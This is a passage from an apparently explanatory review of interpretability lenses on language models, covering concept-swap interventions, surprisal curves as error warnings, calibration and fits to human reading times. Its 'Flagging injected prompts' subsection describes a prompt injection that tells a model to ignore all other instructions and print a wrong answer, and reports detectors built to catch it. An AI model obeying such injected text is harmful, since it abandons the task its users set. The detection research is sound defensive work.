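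$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_j w_j (d_j - \bar d)(r_j - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j (d_j - \bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}}$$

The alignment is a weighted correlation, so it ignores the overall size of the changes. For example, it is 1 when every token's surprisal changes twice as much at the output as under the lens. The weights keep thousands of very unlikely tokens from dominating the correlation.

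To change the state at each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's components along those directions with the components from another input, chosen at random. Values from a real input are less likely to produce a state unlike any the model has processed. Alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Some of the rise is inevitable, because the lens and the model are the same function at the last layer.

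These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on irrelevant features, but they barely address the objection that it skips ahead. In the earlier spider example, the tuned lens combines "spider" and "a number comes next" into "eight" before the model does. Both features matter to the lens and to the model, and erasing either raises the surprisal of "eight" in both, so the lens would pass both tests while still showing the answer too early. The tests show that the lens and the model draw on similar information, averaged over ordinary text, but not that the model has combined this information by the layer in question.

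### Exchanging one concept for another

Replacing a whole hidden state changes everything it holds at once. The Jacobian lens allows a narrower experiment because it assigns each token a direction at each layer, the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. To exchange "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute how much of each the state contains:

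$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the coordinates that best describe the state in terms of the two directions. If the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the exchange makes them 1 and 5. The part of the state at right angles to both directions does not change.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this exchange changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, exchanging the unstated intermediate concept for another of the same kind made the corresponding new answer the model's top answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

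The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "eight", so exchanging it could also have inserted the new answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared exchanging the intermediates with exchanging the answers directly, over different ranges of layers. Exchanging the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model uses "spider" before it has "eight".

They also ran the exchange with the other lenses' directions for the same words. Exchanging the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer substantially more often in all three sizes of Claude. On two-step questions, erasing its directions changed the output distribution roughly twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing those of the other lenses. Yet through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best.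 A readout with low surprisal for the final answer therefore may not identify the directions the model uses in its computation.

A concept can nevertheless be easy to read and irrelevant to the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates in all of them. They then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question:

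| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

The readable word affected the first two answers but not the other two. The exchange did not change the passage itself, so the model could still get the language from there when it continued the text. The result shows that the model can continue the passage without the word "Spanish" at the question. It must still represent the language somewhere to go on writing fluent Spanish.

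Whether the model uses a readable answer can also depend on the layer. In another experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name the country described or, in a second version, any other country. Erasing "France" between 38% and 54% of the network's depth hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. So the country was readable at those layers before the model answered, and the model relied on it more to avoid the word than to say it. Erasing it between 75% and 92% of depth made "France" less likely in both versions.

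Conversely, a model can use information the lens doesn't show, as Sonnet 4.5 did with line lengths. When continuing a text, it can break lines at about the right column, which requires some count of characters. The Jacobian lens showed no numbers while it did this, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at many positions, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

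Failed exchanges are hard to interpret. The exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, which used different questions about the same concept (for example, the capital, language and continent of France). It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other part of the state, or its internal form of "seven" may differ from the direction that the lens assigns to the word. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised the number of successes to 101, so some of the failures occurred because the exchange was too weak.

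### Pairing the surprisal curve with patching

One can test the claims about an answer by measuring surprisal and patching effects at the same layers, on the same prompts:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly with a single token, and have several different questions for each answer. For the answer "eight", these might concern a spider's legs, an octopus's arms and the planets of the solar system.
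2. Plot the surprisal of the answer at the last position under the logit lens and the tuned lens, and subtract its average on unrelated prompts at each layer.
3. At each layer, average the states of all the questions that share an answer, leaving out any question that is the recipient.
4. Patch this average into a question with a different answer and calculate $E_\ell$ from the final surprisal.
5. As a control, patch the average for the recipient's own answer. This should leave its surprisal about where it was. If surprisal rises a lot, the averaged state is too unlike a real one for the test to mean much.
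6. Where the curve falls before patching has any effect, erase the direction that the readout uses for the answer, and see whether the output changes.

Suppose that patching takes effect over layers 22 to 24 of a 28-layer model. The surprisal curves then help to tell apart several hypotheses about the last position:

| Hypothesis | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes the answer at layers 22–24, in the coordinates of the output | Falls at 22–24 | Falls by 24 |
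| It computes the answer at layers 22–24, in other coordinates | Falls after 24 | Falls by 24, if an affine map can decode it |
| Until layer 22 it holds only the ingredients, and the trained map combines them | Stays high until 22 or later | Falls before 22 |
| It holds the answer from layer 15 but doesn't use it, and computes it again at 22–24 | Falls at 15 | Falls by 15 |

Judging only by the logit lens, Qwen's multiplication fits the second row. Under the last row, erasing the answer's direction between layers 15 and 21 should also leave the output unchanged. If the output does change, later layers use the early answer, and the patch may have failed because they combined that answer with the recipient's own words. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that later layers don't use the early answer when the model holds the answer in more than one form, because they can then rely on another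 copy.

The comparison should also cover positions other than the last. In the two-step questions about Mozart's family, the model produced "Maria" at the word "mother" before attention carried it to the end of the prompt. Patching or measuring surprisal only at the last position would have missed this earlier step.

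## Surprisal across layers as a measure of confidence and a warning of error

Patching experiments need questions whose answers the researcher already knows, but a user with a real question doesn't know the answer and has to decide whether to trust the model's. The surprisal curve might help, for example if right answers become likely in early layers and wrong ones only in the last few. Whether it does depends on which surprisals the user can compute without knowing the right answer, and on whether the curve contains information that the final probability doesn't.

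### Confident and wrong

Suppose a question has three options, and the model's output gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong one, 0.01 to the right one and 0.02 to the third.

| Quantity | Value (bits) | Needs the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the correct answer | 6.6 | Yes |
| Surprisal of the model's chosen answer | 0.04 | No |
| Entropy | 0.22 | No |

The two quantities that can be computed without the answer key are both very low, so the model is confident, but its answer is wrong. Both values would be the same if its top choice were correct, so they can't reveal the error. The surprisal of the correct answer would reveal it, but computing that requires the answer key, which makes a warning unnecessary.

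Entropy can also differ between predictions that give the chosen answer the same surprisal. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5. Its surprisal is 1 bit whether one other token has the remaining half or 1,024 others share it equally, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 6 bits in the second. Some of those other tokens may be different ways to begin the same answer, so high entropy doesn't always mean uncertainty about the answer itself.

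The surprisal curve for the chosen answer nearly always falls, whether or not the answer is right, so only the shape of the fall or where it ends can warn of an error.

### Calibration and what training does for it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The result is the expected calibration error. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

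| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | | | 0.09 |

The expected calibration error is 0.09. A system that reported a confidence of 0.72 for every answer would have an error of zero but be useless for deciding which answers to check. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a similar case.

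AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, the model's own confidence has an AUROC of 0.62, and the constant confidence of 0.72 has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the score orders the answers, so the chosen answer's probability (with lower values meaning more uncertainty) and its surprisal always have the same AUROC as warnings of error.

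Training gives some reason to expect a model's output to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives its favorite of two answers a probability of 0.9 but is right only 80% of the time. The average surprisal of the right answer is then 0.79 bits. Lowering the probability to 0.8 reduces this to 0.72 bits, so a loss that averages surprisal favors the lower probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) builds a partly heuristic theory on this connection. It predicts that a model trained with cross-entropy loss will be calibrated on questions like its training data, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The theory makes no such prediction for models that have gone through reinforcement learning, and it predicts that written-out reasoning will break the mechanism.

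No such correction acts directly on a middle layer, because the training loss depends only on the final output. The tuned lens doesn't add one, since its maps are trained to match that output rather than the facts. A tuned-lens probability of 0.7 is at best a forecast that the model's final probability will average 0.7 across such cases, so any overconfidence in the final output carries over to the forecast.

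### Calibration from layer to layer

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used the logit lens to track calibration across the layers of several open models on MMLU. They found a phase in the late layers during which confidence moves closer to accuracy. Earlier work had traced calibration to parts of the last layer, including "entropy neurons", which write in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Such a neuron lengthens the hidden state, which makes the final normalization shrink all the logits. This can lower the model's confidence without changing the order of the answers.

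Singh and colleagues found the same correction in their fake-news experiment. In the 32-layer models, the answer emerged at around layer 22. Confidence then rose above accuracy, and the last layers brought it back down. This happened for all three models on all three datasets. The correction was less complete on GossipCop, the hardest dataset, where the final calibration error was between 0.17 and 0.29.

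These are the results at the last layer on LUN, the dataset with the lowest calibration errors:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, full vocabulary | Calibration error, two options | Accuracy after the worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.070 | 0.096 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.40 |

The two definitions of confidence give errors that differ little in absolute terms, but Mistral's error is twice as large under the two-option definition. Rescaling over "A" and "B" can only raise the probability of the chosen letter, so it makes an overconfident model look worse.

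The choice matters more in the middle layers, where Singh and colleagues don't compare the two. Ordinary words often rank first there, and with the full vocabulary they count as wrong answers. If such words have an average probability of 0.02 at some layer, the calibration error is also 0.02. This is close to LLaMA's value at the output, although the readout has nothing to do with the article. With two options, accuracy at the same layer would be around 50% by chance and confidence would be at least 0.5. A low calibration error in an early layer therefore doesn't show that the model has begun to judge the article, and part of the later rise comes from the answer letters starting to rank first.

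The last column of the table comes from articles rewritten to give fake news the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and real news the style of tabloids. Averaged over four sets of rewrites, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, but confidence on LUN stayed near 0.95 in the upper layers, a surprisal of only 0.07 bits for the chosen answer. Under the worst rewrites, every model did worse than a coin flip on every dataset. In a separate comparison, rewriting articles in a neutral or objective style changed the calibration error by at most 0.10, while a sensational or emotional style raised it by 0.22 to 0.40.

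Singh and colleagues conclude that confidence can't serve as a safety signal when someone may have manipulated the style. They haven't ruled out that sensational rewrites would hurt the models on any task, and they suggest testing this by asking the models for the topic of the same articles. Whether the missing correction could serve as a warning also remains open, because calibration error is defined over a set of articles and the curve for a single article can't show it.

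### Whether the curve improves on the final probability

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, reports that how a word's rank changes across layers predicts errors better than the word's final probability does. The project used the logit lens to rank the text's next word at every layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model. It then combined how steadily the rank improved, how early the word entered the top 100, and how many layers it stayed in the top 10 into a single score. On 32,453 tokens of news, scientific, creative and social-media text, this score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final softmax probability.

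This comparison doesn't show that the path can warn of errors, because the path follows the correct word, and the score can't be computed without knowing that word. If the word is known, its rank at the last layer is a simpler test. The model's prediction is right exactly when the correct word ranks first there, so that rank alone would give an AUROC of 1, and 0.815 is low by comparison. Where the final probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, the score did worse than softmax (0.60 against 0.84), so Rathi recommends it as a supplement.

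Rathi also singles out words whose rank improves sharply only in the last quarter of the network. The model was wrong on 86% of these, even when near-synonyms counted as right. Their mean final probability was 0.035, compared with 0.166 for words that rose early. These averages, from Rathi's own project, suggest that softmax can partly separate the two groups, although Rathi says it can't.

To warn of an error, a score has to track the model's own answer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* tracked this answer with the tuned lens for five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. On average, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose abruptly at the same layers. After the rise, the probability of wrong answers stayed somewhat lower, but the final probability also shows this difference.

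Prediction depth was slightly more informative, since wrong answers tended to settle later. In the paper's table, the correlation between depth and error is positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, but below 0.3 in 58 of them. The paper's text gives somewhat different shares. The largest correlation is 0.48, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on SciQ's science questions, where depth accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in correctness. Even this information may already be contained in the final probability. If two options finish nearly tied, a small fluctuation can swap them in a late layer, so answers with low final confidence will tend to settle late. Testing for this would require comparing answers with the same final probability, which the paper doesn't do.

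MICE, the method of Subramani and colleagues, passes a fairer test. It predicts whether a tool call, such as a request to a weather service, is correct. It uses the logit lens to decode a whole string from each layer, and a separate language model to score how similar each string is to the final one. A small classifier then combines these similarities with the model's final confidence. The strings worked better than the layers' full distributions, which the researchers tried first. The idea behind the method is that a call is more likely to be correct if it took shape gradually over the second half of the network than if it changed drastically in the last few layers.

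Subramani and colleagues compared MICE with two methods that recalibrate the final confidence and ignore the earlier layers. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the raw confidence had a calibration error of 0.184. Recalibration alone and MICE both reduced it to about 0.04, so the earlier layers weren't needed for calibration.

They did help in deciding which calls to make. Suppose a correct call earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and making no call earns nothing. With a probability $p$ of being correct, the call is worth making if $p - (1-p)c > 0$, or

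$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong call loses 9 points, for example, the model should make a call only when $p$ is above 0.9. The table gives the average points per test question over all such thresholds. A system that never makes a call scores zero.

| Model | Better recalibration method | MICE | MICE on unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.118 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
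| Llama3.2-3B | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

These results are for the random forest version of MICE, which averages many decision trees. MICE beat both recalibration methods by a statistically significant margin on all three models. When the classifier had no training examples for a tool, it did worse on two of the models than the recalibration methods, which had seen examples for every tool. The decoded layers therefore add useful information to the final confidence, at least for tools the classifier was trained on. The gain comes from the similarity between decoded strings, so it doesn't show that surprisal curves would add as much.

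Decoding may also discard useful information. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained classifiers on the steps of written-out solutions to predict whether the final answer would be right. Classifiers that used three measures from the logit lens (entropy, the probability of the top token and the rank of the marker that introduces the answer) had an AUROC of 0.765 at the best layer. Those that used the hidden states directly reached 0.87, but only in the late steps, and averaged 0.63 in the early steps.

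### Detecting hard questions instead of wrong answers

A score can predict errors without measuring anything about the particular answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A score that only separates hard questions from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting errors. If the model answers the same hard question ten times, however, that score can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

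*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) tested for this by comparing predictions across questions with predictions among attempts at the same question. AUROC dropped sharply within a question for all the models and benchmarks tested. In a second experiment, the researchers cut solutions off partway, added "The answer is" and let the model finish. The hidden states early in a solution predicted whether it would succeed before the model could produce the answer.

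Recognizing hard questions is useful for deciding which answers to double-check. But a curve can have a high AUROC for this reason alone, without showing how the model reached a particular answer. The tests of prediction depth and MICE both compared different questions, so part of their success may come from differences in difficulty.

### Internal signals from single layers and interventions

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) use the Jacobian lens to look for doubt rather than follow the answer. They collect words that express uncertainty and words that express certainty, and find each word's direction in the hidden state. They then subtract the average certainty direction from the average uncertainty direction, separately for each of four kinds of doubt, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence. After the model has finished reasoning, they measure how strongly the hidden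 state at one layer, two thirds of the way through the network, points toward doubt. Their score, the U-Lens, is this measurement multiplied by the average entropy of the output over the whole reasoning text.

They tested it on three reasoning models with between 24 and 31 billion parameters and on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, trivia, graduate-level questions and olympiad mathematics. Wrong answers tend to come after longer reasoning, so Braun and colleagues also computed AUROC among outputs of similar length:

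| Score | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| TokUR (five runs, four with altered weights) | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Length of the reasoning | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Semantic entropy (ten sampled answers) | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average output entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Average surprisal of the generated tokens | 0.669 | 0.653 |

Counting tokens does better than averaging their surprisal unless one controls for length. With that control, the U-Lens beats the strongest competing score on each model by 0.02 to 0.05. The internal part of the score is less reliable alone. It was clearly better than average output entropy on one model, about equal on another and worse on the third. The improvement therefore comes from combining an internal signal with an ordinary output measure. Since the internal signal comes from one layer and concerns words like "doubtful", the result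 doesn't support using an answer's surprisal curve either.

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measure how hard it is to change a model's answer. They decode the last ten layers at the end of the prompt with the Jacobian lens and take the token that ranks first most often. They then add or subtract increasing amounts of that token's direction in all ten layers until the meaning of the answer changes. The smallest amount that changes it is the margin, and a small margin should mean that the answer is fragile.

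Across three models and five question-answering datasets, wrong answers always had smaller margins on average than correct ones. The margin's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, which was no better than simple output measures on several datasets. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the margin had an AUROC of 0.74, while token entropy had 0.83.

Komanduri and colleagues then combined the margin with each output measure in a logistic regression classifier and tested it on questions not used to fit it. Adding the margin to self-consistency, the agreement among ten sampled answers, always improved the AUROC. For Gemma-3-12B on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The gains over token entropy on the same dataset were much smaller, between 0.006 and 0.025. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, adding the margin to token probability or entropy lowered the AUROC for all three models. The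 margin also takes a lot of computation, since the search can require up to 100 extra answers per question.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on facts about selected people and things. The margins rose for questions about them, as expected if better knowledge makes an answer more stable. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the average margin rose almost as much for subjects left out of the training (0.016 compared with 0.018), so much of that model's increase had a cause other than learning the facts.

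### Flagging injected prompts

It is also possible to spot an unusual surprisal curve without knowing the right answer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a text that a model will process, to change what the model does. Researchers tested whether the tuned lens could be used to detect such prompts on nine tasks, mostly multiple choice, with Pythia 12B. The injected sentence told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

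For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every option at every layer, giving one surprisal curve per option. They fitted standard outlier detectors only to the curves of normal prompts, so the detectors had no examples of the attack. On five of the nine tasks, the detectors separated injected from normal prompts almost perfectly. With logit-lens curves, the detectors did worse on most tasks.

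A simpler method did as well on most tasks. It skips the decoding and measures how far the hidden state at a middle layer is from those of normal prompts. It matched the tuned lens on the five easy tasks, did clearly better on two others, and did clearly worse on only one. The curves were therefore rarely necessary, though they reduce each layer to a few numbers that a person can inspect.

All the injected prompts used the same sentence with a different wrong answer filled in, and the test included no prompts with a harmless extra sentence, so the detectors may have responded to unusual text in general. Such a detector would also miss a wrong answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.97 on an ordinary question, unless the curves for such errors differ from those for right answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, the average curves for right and wrong answers hardly differed.

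## Surprisal across layers and human reading times

Surprisal helps to predict which words people spend longer reading, so a surprisal curve can be compared with human reading times on ordinary text, without the known answers needed to test whether the curve warns of errors. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001, holds that people read a word more slowly the less probable it is after the preceding words. Hale got his probabilities from a parser, a program that assigns probabilities to the possible grammatical structures of an unfinished sentence. Roger Levy developed the theory further in 2008. Most researchers now take the probabilities from the last layer of a language model.

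In the usual form of the theory, reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so each halving of a word's probability adds the same delay, whether from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. Riccio and Maturo cite an analysis of more than 2.2 million data points that supports this linear relationship. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues cite other work that ties reading time to probability itself, in which case the drop from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 would add almost no delay.

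Levy also argued that a reader's mental representations affect a word's difficulty only through the word's probability. If so, how the reader arrives at that probability shouldn't affect the difficulty. Some researchers now test this by using a model's layers as a proxy for how the reader arrives at it.

### Larger models and worse fits

Eye trackers can record gaze duration, the time from a reader's first look at a word until the eyes leave it, or total reading time, which includes later returns. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. In the Maze task, they choose at each step between the real next word and one that doesn't fit. Electrodes on the scalp can record the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

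To score a language model, researchers first predict these measurements from simple properties such as word length and frequency. They then add surprisal and see how much the predictions improve. The regression also covers the preceding words, because a difficult word often slows people down on the next one. The improvement is a gain in log-likelihood. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, a gain of $g$ nats per word corresponds to

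$$g \approx \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances of the errors without and with surprisal. A gain of 12 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per word therefore means that surprisal reduces the error variance by about 2.4%.

Among small models, those that predicted text better also tended to predict reading times better. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler examined the opposite pattern, in which surprisal from the larger models in a family such as GPT-2 fits reading times worse. One explanation is that large models predict rare words too well. A model trained on billions of pages may give a high probability to an obscure name that would slow most readers down.

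In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that the puzzle comes from looking only at the last layer. They used the logit lens to compute surprisal at every layer of 30 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the tuned lens for 14 of them. The table gives some of their logit-lens results as gains in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000, averaged over models and over the layers in each part of the network.

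| Measure and text | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee corpus | 14.1 | 14.9 | 9.8 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 9.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Self-paced reading, UCL sentences | 22.9 | 19.3 | 4.8 |
| Gaze duration, filler sentences | 6.7 | 6.5 | 10.4 |
| Maze, Natural Stories | 1.2 | 5.7 | 23.8 |
| N400, UCL sentences | 56.9 | 22.8 | 22.6 |

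Seven of the datasets contain gaze durations or self-paced reading times. Under the logit lens, the best-fitting layer was in the first 40% of the network for four of them, in the middle fifth for two and in the last fifth for one. When Kuribayashi and colleagues compared each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fitted at least as well as smaller ones.

That comparison between sizes needs some caution, because Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. A larger model usually has more layers and so more chances of a good fit by luck. In an earlier version of the paper with 21 models, they checked what share of the large models' inner layers beat the best last layer in the same family. Under the logit lens the share was typically around 80%, which luck can't easily explain, though it was much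 lower for some Pythia models. The evidence for the advantage of early layers over late ones is stronger, because the averages in the table don't involve choosing a layer.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also conclude that fast human responses match early layers and slow ones match late layers. The Maze task, which is slow, fits this well. The N400 is less clear because the layers that match it best depend on the readout. For the UCL sentences, these are the first fifth of the layers under the logit lens and the last fifth under the tuned lens. An exploratory analysis in the earlier version added other measures, such as the time readers spend rereading a word, and didn't confirm the pattern for them.

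Early layers may fit reading times better because they use less context. In the 21-model version, surprisal from early layers resembled that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it, while surprisal from late layers resembled the output of the most accurate model in the study. Human readers have limited working memory, so they may also use less of the earlier text than late layers do. The gains from using an inner layer were also largest for long and rare words, as expected if the last layer predicts such words better than people can.

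The evidence from other languages is weaker. In tests of five multilingual models on eye-tracking data in 13 languages, a layer before the last fitted reading times best in about 85% of cases. But a layer picked at random from a 24-layer model would come before the last 96% of the time. The best layers were also deeper than in English, and in several languages the larger models still fitted reading times worse.

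### Sentences that mislead the reader

Most of these texts consist of fairly simple sentences. In a garden-path sentence, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" for the main verb and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "fell". Surprisal from ordinary language models rises at words like "fell" but greatly underestimates how much people slow down.

A different group including Kuribayashi studied these sentences layer by layer in 2026. According to Riccio and Maturo, the alignment reversed, and surprisal from later layers fit reading times better at the difficult words. This is compatible with the context explanation, because a readout has to use the whole sentence to detect that "fell" doesn't fit the expected structure. The change in prediction from the first layer to the last also improved the fit beyond surprisal alone.

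A single surprisal value might still be enough to explain garden-path slowdowns if the model's probabilities were closer to those of readers. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning models so that their surprisal better predicts human reading times on garden-path sentences. The fine-tuned models captured the slowdowns on sentences left out of the training and also fitted ordinary reading better than before, so a language model's surprisal can account for the effect. Because the models were trained directly on reading times, the result doesn't show that readers have these probabilities, or that reinterpreting a sentence takes no extra effort.

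### Whether late-resolving words take longer to read

Suppose two words both end at a surprisal of 4 bits, but one reaches that value early in the network and the other only near the output. Riccio and Maturo ask whether people read the second more slowly. They use resolution depth, the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, and compute it with the tuned lens.

They tested it on 81,957 words from eight English corpora, with ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. For eye tracking, their main measure was go-past time, which runs from the first look at a word until the eyes move beyond it and includes any looks back. Their regression already contained the final surprisal and entropy, the word's length, frequency and bigram surprisal, the total change in its curve, and the surprisal from the best single earlier layer. They chose that layer and fitted the regression on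 nine tenths of each corpus at a time, then measured the fit on the remaining tenth, which avoids the selection problem in the 2025 study.

Adding the resolution depth of each word and of the word before it improved the held-out predictions by 0.26 millinats per word (p = 0.001). This is about 2% of the 12.05 millinats gained from final-layer surprisal and about 30% of the 0.85 gained from entropy. By the formula above, it reduces the error variance by roughly 0.05%. The effect was clearest with GPT-2 on OneStop, a corpus of news articles, where an increase of one standard deviation in resolution depth was associated with go-past times 0.6% to 1.3% longer on the word itself and 1.1% to 1.6% longer on the next one, or a few milliseconds for a word that takes 300 milliseconds.

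When Riccio and Maturo shuffled the readouts below the last one, the gain disappeared (−0.016 millinats, p = 0.79). Four untrained networks also produced no gain (−0.03, p = 0.75), but this control is limited because it had to use the logit lens. Under that lens, the trained models gained 0.22, mostly from the first step after the embedding, where GPT-2 and OPT start with an extremely high surprisal for the next word. Without the embedding readout, the trained models' gain fell to 0.01 (p = 0.39).

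That last figure comes from a regression whose other layer-based variables also used the logit lens. When those variables used the tuned lens instead, the gain was 0.16 (p = 0.010). When resolution depth itself used the tuned lens, dropping the embedding readout lowered the gain only from 0.26 to 0.19. The effect in the later layers therefore depends on a trained readout, and there is no untrained network to compare it with. The released tuned lenses are also undertrained, so better ones might make the effect larger or smaller.

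The results differ a lot between corpora. These are the gains averaged over the ten models:

| Corpus | Material | Words analyzed | Gain (millinats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO | A novel | 33,624 | 0.08 |
| OneStop | News articles | 25,359 | 0.51 |
| Natural Stories | Ten stories, self-paced | 9,237 | 0.55 |
| ZuCo | Wikipedia sentences | 4,711 | 0.30 |
| UCL self-paced | Sentences from novels | 3,874 | 0.36 |
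| Provo | Short passages | 2,115 | −0.12 |
| MECO | Encyclopedic texts | 1,732 | −0.20 |
| UCL eye tracking | Sentences from novels | 1,305 | −1.30 |

OneStop and Natural Stories contribute about 85% of the total gain. The gain on the other six corpora is 0.06 (p = 0.16). GPT-2's gain depends on OneStop and Pythia's on Natural Stories, while OPT still shows a gain without either corpus. Treating the eight corpora as a sample gives an estimated gain of 0.07 for an average corpus (p = 0.37), with a range of −0.93 to 1.07 for a new corpus.

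Part of this variation comes from the scoring. Adding two uninformative coefficients worsens predictions by about $1/n$ nats per word on $n$ held-out words, because the regression fits some noise. This loss is 0.03 millinats on GECO but 0.77 on the UCL eye-tracking data. It is the same for shuffled curves, so comparing real curves with shuffled ones removes it. In this comparison, the gain is positive in seven of the eight corpora, and the estimate for an average corpus is 0.23 (p = 0.016). This is better evidence for a real effect than the 0.07, but adding resolution depth is still likely to worsen predictions on a small dataset.

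It's harder to show that the timing of the change itself matters. For a curve that only falls, resolution depth is a rescaled average of the surprisal across the layers, so the two contain the same information once the start and end of the curve are known. The average alone gives a gain of 0.14, and adding resolution depth brings another 0.10, which falls short of significance (p = 0.067). Averaging surprisal is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities from all the layers. Human expectations may be closer to this mean than to any single layer's readout, in which case the depth of the change has no effect of its own. Riccio and Maturo consider both this explanation and the possibility that words that take more computation also take readers more time.

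Prediction depth, the largest drop and the 10% settling rule gave no gain, so the match with readers doesn't extend to them. This doesn't show that they are bad measures of a model.

Among words with the same final surprisal, those that resolved late tended to be shorter and more frequent, and were more often function words. Under the largest GPT-2, common examples in OneStop were "and", "in" and "a". Such words can resolve late even though determiners were earlier found to reach the top rank in early layers. A frequent word starts with a low surprisal under the tuned lens, which can't fall much in the early layers, so changes in later layers get more weight in its average. Riccio and Maturo suggest that such words often begin a new phrase, where the wider context has to settle what comes next. Word type isn't the whole explanation, since "the" was common among both early and late words and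 controlling for function words left the gain unchanged.

### Readers with different vocabularies

The layers that best predict reading may also depend on the reader. In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) used eye-tracking data from people reading English as a second language. They used the logit lens to measure surprisal across the layers of 12 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and compared the 276 readers in the top quarter on a vocabulary test with the 228 in the bottom quarter.

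Each group has a "predictive depth", which is the average layer when each layer is weighted by how much its surprisal improves the prediction of reading times. Unlike resolution depth, which describes a single word, it describes a whole dataset. If all layers improved the prediction equally, predictive depth would be about 0.5.

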